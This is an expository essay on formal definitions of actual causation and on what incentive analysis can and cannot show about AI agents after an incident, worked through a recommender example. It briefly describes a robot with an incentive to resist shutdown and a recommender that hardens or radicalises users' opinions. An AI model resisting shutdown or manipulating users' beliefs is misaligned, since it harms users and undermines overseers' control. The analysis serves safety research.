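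"Act" also misses some causes. In the example of the lightning and the match, neither has an active route to the fire. Hitchcock therefore defines a weakly active route. To test for one, the investigator may also change variables off the route, provided that those changes alone would not affect the outcome or anything on the route between the cause and the outcome. Removing the match is allowed because the forest would still burn, and without the match the fire depends on the lightning. Hitchcock admits that this version is less intuitive and less well motivated.

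Some but-for causes also fail "Act" if we apply it literally. Suppose a captain orders two riflemen to fire, both obey, and either shot is enough to kill the prisoner. The order is a but-for cause, because without it the prisoner would have lived. But to test the route through one rifleman, we have to hold the other's shot fixed, and then the prisoner dies with or without the order, so neither route is active. Hitchcock allows in a footnote that people sometimes judge the net effect along all routes together, which the but-for test measures. It is therefore safer to run the but-for test first and look for active routes only if the event fails that test.

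### The modified Halpern–Pearl definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, also holds variables at their actual values, but without reference to routes. A cause can be one event or several together, which he writes $\vec X = \vec x$. It is an actual cause of the outcome φ, in model *M* and context $\vec u$, if three conditions hold:

- **AC1:** $\vec X = \vec x$ and φ both actually happened.
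- **AC2:** For some set of variables $\vec W$ and some alternative setting $\vec x'$, the outcome does not happen if we change $\vec X$ to $\vec x'$ and hold $\vec W$ at its actual values $\vec w$. In symbols, $\varphi_{\vec x',\vec w}(\vec u)$ is false, where the subscripts mark the values we set.
- **AC3:** No smaller part of $\vec X = \vec x$ meets the first two conditions.

AC2 is the main condition. When $\vec W$ is empty, it is the but-for test. If that test fails, the investigator looks for a set of variables that satisfies AC2 when they are held at their actual values, and one such set is enough. AC3 rules out causes with unnecessary parts. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

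The standard example of late preemption has Suzy and Billy both throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have done so a moment later. A model with variables only for the two throws and the shattering treats the children symmetrically, so Halpern adds a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle:

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = BT \wedge \neg SH, \qquad BS = SH \vee BH$$

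*ST* and *BT* stand for the throws, *SH* and *BH* for the hits, and *BS* for the shattering. The symbol ∧ means "and". On this occasion both children throw, so *ST* = 1 and *BT* = 1. The other values are *SH* = 1, *BH* = 0 and *BS* = 1.

If Suzy had not thrown, Billy's rock would have hit the bottle, so her throw is not a but-for cause. But Billy's rock did not actually hit, so we can hold *BH* at 0. The bottle then stays whole without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because whichever variables we hold at their actual values, Suzy's rock still shatters the bottle without his throw.

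In the example of the lightning and the match, the forest still burns if we remove the lightning, even if we hold the match at its actual value. Only removing both prevents the fire. Under the modified definition, the cause is therefore the lightning and the match together, and each is "part of a cause". If the fire had required both, each would have been a cause in its own right. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause in his sense.

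The last of the standard cases is the switch. An engineer flips a switch, which sends an approaching train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on and the train arrives as it would have done anyway. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. But suppose the model has one variable for the train's taking the right-hand track (*RT*) and another for its taking the left (*LT*). With *F* for the flip and *A* for arrival,

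$$RT = F, \qquad LT = \neg F, \qquad A = RT \vee LT$$

The train did not take the left-hand track, so we may hold *LT* at 0. Without the flip, it then takes neither track and never arrives, and the flip becomes a cause. (The way in which the choice of variables affects such results is a subject in itself. Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, uses extra variables to separate stories that fit the same description.)

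### The versions of 2001 and 2005

Halpern and Pearl's two earlier versions let us hold $\vec W$ at values it did not actually have. To test the lightning, we can suppose that the arsonist dropped no match. The fire then depends on the lightning, so under these versions the lightning is a cause by itself, and so is the match.

Without a limit on this freedom, we could count Billy's throw as a cause by supposing that Suzy had not thrown. The 2001 version therefore adds a sufficiency condition. If we leave the cause as it was and give $\vec W$ its hypothetical values, the outcome must still happen, even if we put any of the remaining variables back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle doesn't shatter if Suzy doesn't throw, Billy does, and we put *BH* back to its actual value of 0.

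The 2005 version is stricter, because the outcome must also still occur when only some of the variables in $\vec W$ take their hypothetical values. Hopkins and Pearl had found a case that required this. *A* loads *B*'s gun but *B* does not shoot, while *C* loads and fires his own gun and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 version, we can suppose that *B* shot and *C* did not. The death then depends on *A* loading *B*'s gun, so loading it counts as a cause even though *B* never fired it. Under the 2005 version, we must also consider the case where neither *B* nor *C* shoots. The prisoner then lives even though *A* loaded the gun, so loading it does not count as a cause.

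The modified definition allows variables to be frozen only at their actual values, so we cannot suppose that *B* shot, and the definition needs no sufficiency condition. This restriction also avoids some strange results. Halpern cites an example by Livengood in which candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2. Under the earlier versions, the two people who voted for B did not cause A's victory, but they would count as causes if there were also a third candidate who got no votes. Under the modified definition, they are not causes in either case.

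Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions of the definition. He also proves that any part of a cause under the modified version is a cause under both earlier versions, though the reverse does not hold.

### Preemption or a switch?

If we add the bullet, *B*, to "Backup", its equations become *B* = *T*, *S* = ¬*T* and *V* = *B* ∨ *S*. Apart from the letters, these are the same equations as in the train example. A definition that depends only on the equations and the actual values must treat the two cases alike. Yet it seems clear that Trainee killed Victim and that flipping the switch did not cause the train to arrive.

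Beckers and Vennekens, in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, resolve the conflict by giving up the usual judgement about Trainee. They hold that causation is asymmetric, meaning that an event is a cause of an outcome only if its absence would not also have been a cause of that outcome. Flipping the switch sends the train to its destination by one track, and not flipping it sends the train there by the other, so neither is a cause of the train's arrival. The same is true of Trainee's shooting or not shooting if Supervisor was certain to succeed.

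They think we judge otherwise because we don't really believe she was certain to succeed. She might have missed or lost her own nerve. If the model includes those possibilities and we don't know how they would have turned out, Victim might have lived without Trainee's shot, so the shot may have been a cause. To remove the doubt, they use an example in which Victim is tied to the railway line beyond the point where the tracks rejoin, and Trainee flips the switch. Victim's death no longer seems to be an effect of what Trainee did.

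Others try to keep both judgements. According to Beckers and Vennekens, Weslake uses the small model without the bullet for preemption and the larger one only for switches. Hitchcock, and Halpern and Pearl, accept both models for preemption but object to the larger one for particular switches. Halpern and Hitchcock, for example, argued that *LT* and *RT* are logically related because a train can't be on two tracks at once. Beckers and Vennekens reply that this is a fact of physics, not logic, and that Terrorist could have pushed the detonator with both hands. If the investigator has to object to the model case by case, the definition itself does not separate switches from preemption.

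### Definitions based on production

Another group of definitions requires the cause to have helped produce the outcome. These definitions build on the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in 1985. An event passes directly if it belongs to some set of actual facts that guarantees the outcome but would not guarantee it without that event. An event can also pass indirectly, through a chain of such steps. The lightning passes because it guarantees the fire by itself.

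Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, compare several of these definitions with the Halpern–Pearl versions and with their own. They attribute to Beckers and Vennekens (2018) a definition that combines NESS with asymmetry. The event must pass the NESS test, and some alternative to it must fail that test for the same outcome. Flipping the switch is then not a cause, because leaving it alone would also have passed the test, by way of the left-hand track. But the definition rules out Suzy's throw for the same reason. If she had not thrown, her rock would not have hit, and that fact together with Billy's throw would have guaranteed that his rock hit.

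The comparison may be unfair to Beckers and Vennekens. Their paper on transitivity leaves out late preemption, which they say they have dealt with elsewhere by taking timing into account. The formulation that Lee and Bareinboim test comes from a later paper by Beckers and does not take timing into account.

Under Beckers's CNESS definition (2021), as Lee and Bareinboim set it out, a cause must pass the NESS test along some path, and an alternative to it must not pass the test along any part of that path. Suzy's throw now counts as a cause, since without it the bottle would have shattered by a path through Billy's rock instead. Unfortunately, the switch also counts, because the left-hand track is a different path too.

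In his nondeterministic account (2025), Beckers allows equations that permit more than one value. According to Lee and Bareinboim, the investigator may remove certain arrows to simplify the model, and then checks whether the outcome could have failed to occur without the event. If we remove the arrow from the left-hand track to arrival, a train that doesn't take the right-hand track might or might not arrive, so the flip counts as a cause on this account too.

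Lee and Bareinboim's own definition also lets the investigator hold other variables fixed, at any values, but only variables that would have stayed the same if the candidate cause had been different. For *X* = *x* to be a cause of *Y* = *y*, there must be an alternative value *x*′ that meets three conditions:

- **Dependence:** with *X* at *x*′ and the chosen variables held fixed, the outcome does not happen, and no smaller selection of these variables would be enough to prevent it.
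- **Production:** on some directed path from *X* to *Y*, every variable in between changes and is itself a cause of the outcome.
- **Asymmetry:** if *X* had been *x*′, that value would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

Which track the train takes depends on the switch, so we cannot hold either track variable fixed. The train would arrive even without the flip, so the flip is not a cause of its arrival. Billy's throw does not depend on Suzy's, so we may suppose that he did not throw. The shattering then depends on Suzy's throw through her rock hitting the bottle, and that hit is also a cause. Billy's throw fails the production condition because his rock does not hit the intact bottle whether or not we include his throw.

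But this definition does not make Trainee's shot a cause. We cannot hold Supervisor's decision fixed, because it depends on what Trainee does, and unless we hold it fixed, Victim dies whether or not Trainee shoots. Lee and Bareinboim accept this and class early preemption as a kind of switch. They offer two ways to recover the usual judgement that the shot is a cause. One is to describe the outcome more finely, for instance as death by Trainee's bullet, which would not have happened without his shot. The other borrows the legal doctrine that a voluntary act by someone else breaks the chain of causation. If the modeller declares Supervisor's decision voluntary, we remove the arrows into it and hold it at its actual value, which makes the shot a cause.

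### How the tests compare

The table gives the results for the three cases, using the four-variable model of the switch. The last six rows restate the comparison in Lee and Bareinboim, and the first two come from applying the definitions to the same equations.

| Test | Did the flip cause the arrival? | Did Suzy's throw cause the shattering? | Did the lightning cause the fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
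| But-for | No | No | No |
| Active route | Yes | Yes | No (yes if weakly active routes count) |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2001 and 2005 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern–Pearl, modified (2015) | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a cause |
| NESS with asymmetry (2018) | No | No | Yes |
| CNESS (2021) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nondeterministic (2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Productive actual causation (2026) | No | Yes | Yes |

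In their published table, Lee and Bareinboim mark results as correct or incorrect. The correct answers are no, yes and yes, and only their own definition gets all three. However, they chose the cases. Their "preemption" case is Suzy and Billy, and the table omits "Backup", where anyone who thinks that Trainee killed Victim would judge their definition incorrect.

The marking also depends on judgements that some people reject. Halpern and Pearl thought it not too odd to call the switch a cause if the investigator has in mind that a track might fail. Lewis had no clear intuitions about symmetric overdetermination, and thought such cases didn't help in choosing between theories. BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book of the same name, concludes that we can't expect everyone to agree with a theory on every case, but that it should at least give clear answers in the cases it is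 meant for. Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

### Normality and defaults

Some judgements about causes depend on what people consider normal. Suppose Assassin decides not to poison Victim's coffee. Bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and Victim survives. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the survival. But the antidote is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition, because they allow us to suppose that Assassin used the poison. Under the modified definition, the antidote and Assassin's restraint are jointly a cause, so the antidote is still part of a cause.

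Halpern and Hitchcock deal with this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. A situation can be used to show that something was a cause only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. A coffee with poison and no antidote does not qualify, so the antidote is not even part of a cause. The same rule excludes the situation in which the train vanishes between two tracks, because a train that stays off the left-hand track when the switch points left is less normal than one that goes where the switch sends it.

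Normality also explains why people say that a match caused a fire and seldom mention the oxygen, though both are but-for causes. But the ranking can't correct every definition. Suppose that both tracks are blocked and the train never arrives. The 2001 and 2005 versions count the flip as a cause, because the train would have needed the left-hand track if that track had been clear. The ranking doesn't exclude that possibility, since a clear track is more normal than a blocked one. The modified definition gives the expected answer, that the flip was not a cause, without using the ranking, because the left-hand track was in fact blocked.

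Lee and Bareinboim prefer to consider normality separately, after the structural test, because otherwise nobody can tell which of the two produced the result. Others argue that normality is part of what people mean by a cause. Keeping the two separate has a practical advantage when an incident involves an AI agent, because the standard of normal behaviour might come from an operating procedure or developer's specification that the people under investigation wrote.

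### Choosing a test

The but-for test should come first because people seldom dispute a positive result. All three versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition count every but-for cause as a cause. Beckers and Vennekens adopt the basic principle that dependence is enough for causation, and Lee and Bareinboim's definition accepts the but-for causes in their worked examples. The captain's order shows why "Act" must be used together with the but-for test.

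Describing the outcome more specifically can also make the definitions agree. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, Alice and Bob both send a file to a server. If the server keeps only the first file to arrive, and Alice's arrives first, all the definitions they compare agree that she caused the server's contents and Bob did not. If it keeps only the last file, Bob caused the contents. If it merges the files, both did. But if the question is only whether the server received some file, the case becomes symmetric overdetermination.

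If the but-for test fails, the investigator should find out why the outcome would have happened anyway:

- Another process ran at the same time and was also enough. The definitions then differ mainly over whether each event is a cause or only part of one. How much responsibility each bears is a further question.
- Another process was under way but arrived too late. The Halpern–Pearl versions, CNESS and productive actual causation all pick out the one that got there first, provided that the model records which one did.
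- The event itself held back or redirected the other process. Here the definitions disagree most, and the result may depend on whether the investigator thinks of the case as preemption or as a switch.

The last of these could easily arise with a recommender. Suppose a platform emails a political post in the evening to every user who did not see it in her feed. Carla sees the post in her feed, gets no email, and her opinion hardens. If she had missed it, the email would have had the same effect. This case has the same structure as "Backup", with the feed as Trainee and the email as Supervisor.

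Showing Carla the post in the feed did not cause her change of opinion under the but-for test, but it did under Hitchcock's test, all versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition, and CNESS. Beckers and Vennekens would call the feed a possible cause if the email could have failed, perhaps because Carla doesn't always open her email. Under Lee and Bareinboim's definition, the feed was not a cause unless the outcome variable records which channel changed her mind. Their exception for voluntary acts hardly fits an automated email, but it would fit a friend who decided not to forward the post because Carla had already seen it.

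Computing time may limit which definitions are practical for larger models. Lee and Bareinboim tested the definitions on randomly generated models with two-valued variables and a limit of ten seconds. Their programs for the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, NESS with asymmetry and CNESS exceeded the limit beyond about 12 variables. The program for their own definition typically took less than a second with 20 variables, as long as none had more than three direct causes. An investigator who already suspects one event can often avoid a full search by testing only a few variables that make sense to hold fixed.

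The platform and Carla could agree on every fact and equation and still disagree about whether the feed caused her opinion to harden. An incident report should therefore name the test it used, the alternative it compared the event with, the variables it held fixed and any assumptions about what was normal. A fuller finding than "The feed caused the change" would be "If the feed had shown Carla an ordinary post, and the email had still not gone out, her opinion would not have hardened." Someone who thinks it wrong to hold the email fixed can then see where they disagree.

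## Why an incentive to influence something does not show that the agent did

Carla's opinion hardened after she saw a political post in her feed. Suppose the person investigating her case has an incentive analysis from before the recommender's launch, which found an instrumental control incentive on users' opinions. That finding doesn't show that the recommender changed Carla's mind, and a finding of no incentive wouldn't have ruled that out. The graph can settle some questions about single events, but only when a path from the decision is missing.

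All of this follows from the published definitions of incentives and actual causes, and a reader can check it with arithmetic on the recommender. As before, 30% of users harden only if they see a political post, 20% are hardened anyway, and 50% never harden. Only hardened users click on political posts. These posts get 0.5 clicks per user and ordinary posts get 0.1, so the recommender shows everyone political posts.

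### When no path leads to the outcome

If the graph is right and has no directed path from a decision *D* to a variable *X*, then *D* did not cause *X*'s value in any context. While proving a theorem about what AI agents intend in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) note in passing that without such a path, the agent cannot cause any outcome of the variable, "intentionally or otherwise".

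The argument uses a lemma that Everitt and colleagues take from earlier work by Galles and Pearl. If no directed path leads from *D* to *X*, then changing *D* makes no difference to *X*, whatever other variables we set and whatever values we set them to:

$$X_{d,w}(\varepsilon) = X_{d',w}(\varepsilon) \quad \text{for all } d, d', w, \varepsilon$$

Here *w* stands for the values of the other variables we set, and ε for the context. The proof goes through the variables in causal order. If we change only *D*, another variable can change only if one of its direct causes has changed, so the change can spread only along arrows leading away from *D*.

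For the but-for test, we set no other variables. By the lemma, *X* would then have been the same under any other decision, so the decision fails the test.

The modified Halpern–Pearl definition tests whether the decision *D* caused the outcome by changing *D* while holding some other variables at their actual values. By the lemma, *X* is the same as if we had left *D* alone. In that case every variable we set would have its actual value, so *X* would too, and the outcome still happens. *D* can't be part of a joint cause either. If changing *D* and some other variable together prevented the outcome, changing the other variable alone would prevent it too, and the definition doesn't allow causes with unnecessary parts.

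The 2001 and 2005 versions, which allow hypothetical values for the other variables, require the outcome to disappear when we change the decision and to remain when we restore it. The lemma implies that *X* has the same value in both cases, so no decision can meet both requirements. Hitchcock's active routes and Lee and Bareinboim's production condition both require a directed path.

The recommender's diagram has no arrow from the post to the kind of user, so the post Ana saw did not make her persuadable. The recommender's earlier posts may have, but the diagram has a node for only one post, and anything the recommender did to Ana last year is part of the background. An investigator who uses a missing path to clear the agent also has to trust that the modeller was right to leave out the arrows. A strange incident may be the first evidence that one of those arrows belongs in the diagram.

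A diagram can admit no control incentive on *X* even when it has a path from the decision to *X*. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through *X* to a utility, and the break may be between *X* and the utility. In that case, *X* did not cause the agent's utility, but the decision may well have caused *X*.

The other is that the outcome would have been the same whatever the agent did. Ward and colleagues treat this as enough to show that the decision was not an actual cause. But their appendix uses Halpern's modified definition of actual causation, and Carla's case is a counterexample under that definition. Her opinion would have hardened whatever was in her feed, but it does depend on the feed if we hold fixed that the email was not sent. Their result that an agent does not intend an outcome it could not have changed still holds, because their proof that intention requires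 causation establishes but-for causation, which is all the result needs.

### What an incentive does guarantee

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if its expected utility would change if its decision stayed the same but *X* took the value it would have had under another decision. Expected utility is an average over contexts, so the utility itself must differ in at least one context that has positive probability given what the agent observed. In that context, the other decision would have changed *X*, since otherwise the utility would have been the same. So an optimal agent's decision is a but-for cause of *X* in at least one possible context, but that context may not be the one that occurred.

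Political posts get clicks from 50% of users. The post hardens the opinions of 30% of all users, and the other 20% would have had hardened opinions anyway. So 40% of the clicks come from people whose opinions the post did not change. The recommender observes nothing about its users, so its incentive is the same whether it shows a post to Ana, who is persuadable, or to Ben, who is not.

With the equations and probabilities, we can get a little more out of an incentive. Without the post's effect on opinion, clicks would fall from 0.5 to 0.2 per user. Users whose opinions would be the same either way contribute nothing to that gap, and each of the others contributes at most one click. So the post must make a difference to the opinions of at least 30% of users. In general,

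$$P(X_d \neq X) \;\ge\; \frac{\left|\,\mathbb{E}[U] - \mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}]\,\right|}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

where $u_{\max}$ and $u_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible utilities. The bound is a fact about the population under an optimal policy. Someone asking about one hardened user needs a different number, the probability of necessity, which is 60% here (0.3 / 0.5).

Ward and colleagues give the example of a recommender that earns reward when a user watches what it shows. Awake users watch only shows that match their taste or are addictive, so the recommender has an incentive to control whether they watch. But sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running. The app still counts her as watching, so the recommender's choice makes no difference on that occasion.

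If the recommender could tell that she was asleep, it would have no incentive in that situation. The more an agent observes, the fewer contexts remain to average over. If its observations settled every background factor that mattered, only one context would remain, and an incentive in that situation would imply that an optimal decision was a but-for cause of *X* on that occasion. A recommender that works from click histories observes far less than this.

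The guarantee also assumes that the agent's policy is optimal, but a trained system's policy may not be. CoinRun is a video game in which an agent should collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. In the standard version, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. Ward and colleagues recount that when researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. The game's objective creates an incentive to collect the coin, but it would be wrong to infer that this agent tried to collect it.

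### Causing something without an incentive to

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. In Ward and colleagues' diagram of this example, arrows lead from Bob's decision to the insurance money and to the car, but only the money has an arrow to his utility. So Bob has no instrumental control incentive on the car, even though his fire destroyed it.

The redesigned recommender is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, and it has much the same effect on its users. Everitt and colleagues warn that the prediction mustn't include the effect of posts the user has already read, and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were the only one on offer.

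Even if the model predicts perfectly, political posts still score higher, at 0.2 to 0.1, and the opinions of the same 30% of users harden. For each of these users, the post is a but-for cause of the hardened opinion, although the recommender has no incentive to influence opinion. Actual clicks are still 0.5 per user, but the recommender isn't rewarded for the extra 0.3.

The redesign changes what the recommender does only if the recommender would have chosen differently without the clicks it gained by hardening people. Suppose 5% of users were hardened initially, instead of 20%. The original recommender would still choose political posts, which would get 0.35 clicks per user, compared with 0.1 for ordinary posts. The redesigned one would expect only 0.05 clicks per user from political posts, so it would switch to ordinary posts.

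With the original 20%, small changes to the set-up give every combination of incentive and effect:

| What the recommender earns | Optimal post | Incentive on opinion? | Users hardened by the posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | Political | Yes | 30% |
| Clicks predicted from original opinions | Political | No | 30% |
| Actual clicks, minus 2 points for each user whose opinion differs from what an ordinary post would have left | Ordinary | Yes | None |
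| Actual clicks, if 60% of users click on ordinary posts | Ordinary | No | None |

The diagram has a path from the post through opinion to the reward in both the first and third rows, so the path test gives the same result for a recommender that gets more reward by hardening people's opinions and one that avoids hardening them.

Preemption can also produce a cause without an incentive. If the backup email always works as well as the post, users' opinions are the same whichever post the feed shows, so the recommender has no incentive to influence opinion. It still puts political posts in the feed because they get more clicks there. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the feed post is a cause of opinion for Carla and every other persuadable user. The incentive definition excludes these cases, as the but-for test does, because both allow the email to change in response to the feed.

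### Side effects and path-specific objectives

The redesigned recommender does have what Carey calls an impact incentive on opinion, which is a better warning to its designers than the absence of a control incentive. But as evidence about Carla, an impact incentive has the same limitation, because a large enough change in a single context can satisfy the definition.

The conference tutorial *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023) contrasts designers' two main remedies for unwanted influence. Impact measures, such as the penalty in the table, try to avoid changing the variable. Path-specific objectives "don't try to change" it, which is a weaker aim.

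In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed these objectives for "delicate state". A part of the environment is delicate if a good reward for it is hard to specify and an agent could easily harm it by deliberate action. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The method scores each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after some default action.

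If the default is an ordinary post, the recommender's reward for the political post is 0.2, because we count the clicks it would get if opinions were as an ordinary post would have left them. The same 0.2 was one side of the comparison that revealed the incentive. Farquhar and colleagues treat the redesign by Everitt and colleagues as a special case of their method, in which the delicate state is held fixed at its starting value.

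They note that a policy that is optimal for such an objective may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect. Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if the state is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They think an example can show that a system is unstable, but that stability is hard to prove. The recommender's users are an unstable system, because 30% of them harden after a political post whatever the reason for showing it.

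In one of their two experiments, an agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short route. An agent with a path-specific objective scores the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long one.

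Farquhar and colleagues then made the second agent take a random action 10% of the time, so it occasionally knocks the person into the river by accident and, finding the path clear, takes the short way. The log of such a run contains a push followed by the short way, just as the ordinary agent's log would. In both cases the push put the person in the river, but nobody could tell from the log that only the ordinary agent had an incentive to do this.

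The other experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. All three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences compared with ordinary training, with similar accuracy. But preferences drifted even when the system recommended articles at random. They also drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which is what happens when recommendations are accurate. The simulation assumed that users become more interested in whatever they see, so some drift was bound to occur. We therefore can't use it to estimate how much drift to expect on a real platform, but it does show that an agent with no incentive to change preferences can change them a good deal.

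Side effects can also be systematic. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman objected in 2021 that an agent might systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to control, if that variable carries information about the agent's utility. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and give an example. Suppose the content that most interests a user, given her present views, would also radicalise her. A recommender that only tried to match her present views would then steadily radicalise her, and to an investigator the result could look just like manipulation.

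### Effects that cancel out

In an earlier example, contrarian users cancelled out the persuadable ones, which removed the incentive to influence opinion. Such cancellation can also mislead an investigator. Suppose 20% of users harden their opinions only if they see a political post, 20% do so only if they don't see one, 10% do so whatever they see, and 50% never do.

Either kind of post leaves 30% of users hardened, but the two groups only partly overlap. Political posts get 0.3 clicks per user and are still the better choice. The recommender has no incentive to influence users' opinions, even though its choice of post determines the opinions of 40% of them.

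In a randomised experiment, 30% of the users shown each kind of post would end up hardened. The platform might well take this result as confirming the incentive analysis.

Consider one user who saw a political post and ended up with a hardened opinion. In this population, two in three such users hold that opinion because of the post (0.2 / 0.3), compared with three in five in the original population, where the recommender did have an incentive. So the post is more likely to have caused this user's hardened opinion in the model without the incentive.

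The cancellation depends on the agent being unable to tell the groups apart. If the recommender had a record of which users were persuadable, it would have a control incentive on their opinions. A political post would get a click from each of them, but none if their opinions stayed as an ordinary post would have left them. The record would create this incentive without changing how any user reacts to a post. An impact incentive exists with or without the record.

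### A log without incidents

Conversely, a clean record does not show that there was never an incentive. A platform might point out that it has shown political posts for a month without anyone complaining that their opinion had changed. For several reasons, this is weak evidence that there was no incentive to change opinions.

Most platforms log posts and clicks, but they record opinions only if somebody surveys the users. Even if the log included opinions, a reader could not use it to distinguish Ana's case from Ben's.

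The contexts that create the incentive may also be rare. Suppose only 1% of users were persuadable and 20% would harden anyway, as before. The recommender would still have a control incentive on opinion, since clicks would fall from 0.21 to 0.20 per user without its effect on opinion. But more than a third of random samples of 100 users would contain no persuadable user (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

An agent may have an incentive but no occasion to act on it. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that must fetch coffee and therefore has reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off first. If nobody tries, the log will contain no resistance. The agent may also be too weak to find the policy that the incentive favours. Carey and colleagues say that incentive analysis predicts behaviour only imperfectly, and on the assumption that the agent is "smart enough" to do what helps it achieve its goals. The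 absence of a behaviour from a weak system's log is therefore poor evidence about what a stronger system trained on the same objective would do.

To refute an incentive, the evidence has to bear on the model. In the recommender, clicks on political posts depend only on whether the user is hardened. If an experiment found the same share of hardened users after both kinds of post, it would show that there was no incentive on opinion. (As the cancelling effects showed, it would not clear the recommender of having changed anyone's opinion.)

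### What incentive analysis was built for

A defender of incentive analysis could reply that it wasn't designed to investigate incidents. Everitt and colleagues begin with the problem of choosing an objective that will lead to safe and fair behaviour, which arises before there is any event to explain. The 2023 tutorial also separates auditing a fixed model from evaluating a training procedure. Auditing a model for fairness means choosing a fairness measure and calculating it for that model, while evaluating the training procedure means asking whether every optimal policy would violate that measure. On this view, incentive analysis shouldn't be criticised for failing to show what happened to Ana.

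This seems right. But if the designers' diagram is right and has no directed path from the decision to a variable, they know before launch that the decision will not affect that variable for any user, which no investigation can show.

The defender could add that an incentive result still helps investigators form hypotheses after an incident. They can use it to identify a variable that somebody should have been measuring, a path by which the agent might have affected that variable, and a specific counterfactual to test, such as what Ana's opinion would have been after an ordinary post.

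The recommender's incentive to influence users does not always give an investigator more reason to suspect that it hardened Ana's opinion. Whether the post hardened her opinion depends on which post she saw and what kind of user she is. The recommender's reward affects her opinion only through the choice of post, which the log already records. Under both the original reward and the redesigned one, the recommender shows everyone political posts, and 60% of the users who end up hardened do so because of the post. The investigator would therefore learn nothing more about Ana from knowing which reward the designers used.

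That changes if the recommender can select its audience. Suppose it can see each user's kind, and therefore her original opinion. With the original reward, it shows political posts to the persuadable and the already hardened, and the figure is still 60%. With the redesigned reward, it shows those posts only to the already hardened, because it expects no one else to click on them, and the figure is zero. So the investigator should find out what the recommender could observe about Ana before giving the incentive any weight.

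### Which inferences hold

In the table, *D* is the agent's decision and *X* is the variable it allegedly influenced. Every row assumes the diagram or model is correct.

| Known | Proposed conclusion | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| No directed path leads from *D* to *X*. | *D* did not cause *X*'s value on this occasion. | Yes, under the but-for test and all three Halpern–Pearl versions. |
| The diagram admits no control incentive on *X*. | *D* did not cause *X*'s value. | Only if the missing part of the path is between *D* and *X*. Bob had no incentive on Alice's car. |
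| *X* would have been the same whatever the agent did on this occasion. | *D* did not cause *X*'s value. | Yes under the but-for test. No under the Halpern–Pearl versions, as Carla's email shows. |
| The agent has a control incentive on *X*. | *D* caused *X*'s value on this occasion. | No. Ben's opinion was going to be hardened anyway. |
| The agent has a control incentive on *X* and follows an optimal policy. | *D* is a but-for cause of *X*'s value in some context with positive probability. | Yes. The size of the utility gap gives a minimum for how often. |
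| The same, and the agent's observations settled every background factor that mattered. | *D* was a but-for cause of *X*'s value on this occasion. | Yes, if the incentive holds given those observations. |
| The agent has an impact incentive on *X*. | *D* caused *X*'s value on this occasion. | No. The definition requires a change in only one context. |
| The model contains no control incentive on *X*. | *D* affects nobody's *X*. | No. Effects on different people may cancel out, or *X* may be a side effect. |
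| *D* caused *X*'s value on this occasion. | The agent had a control incentive on *X*. | No. The redesigned recommender still hardens 30% of users. |
| The log contains no incidents involving *X*. | The agent has no control incentive on *X*. | No. The relevant contexts may be rare, or the agent may be too weak to exploit them. |

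## Why an incentive to use information does not show what caused a decision

Value of information and response incentives concern what an optimal agent would use in deciding. They do not establish what caused a particular decision, such as why a university's system predicted that an applicant would fail, or whether an agent shut down because somebody told it to. Information can be valuable without causing the outcome it helps to predict, and an agent may have an incentive to respond to a variable that made no difference on a particular occasion. The absence of a response incentive does not rule out causation either. A diagram may admit no response incentive on gender even though gender caused the applicant's rejection.

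### Useful information need not be a cause

In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) holds that a causal explanation of an outcome gives its actual causes. One of his examples shows that a good predictor may not be a cause. A bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times her savings exceeds 225,000. Customers with savings above 1,000,000 take out a safety deposit box. Every customer with a box therefore qualifies for a loan, and a model trained on past applications could learn to predict approval from the box. But taking out a box would not help anyone qualify, because high savings lead to both the box and the loan.

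Suppose a broker's system decides which customers to put forward for this loan. It earns 1 for each customer it puts forward who qualifies and loses 1 for each who doesn't. A tenth of its customers have a box, and a fifth of the others qualify. If the system can't see who has a box, it does best to put nobody forward. If it can, it puts forward only the box holders and earns an average of 0.1 per customer across all its customers. So the box has value of information, although it has no effect on who qualifies.

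Suppose Dora has a box, the system puts her forward, and she gets the loan. She would have qualified without the box. The box caused the system to put her forward and so indirectly helped her get the loan, but only because the system used it.

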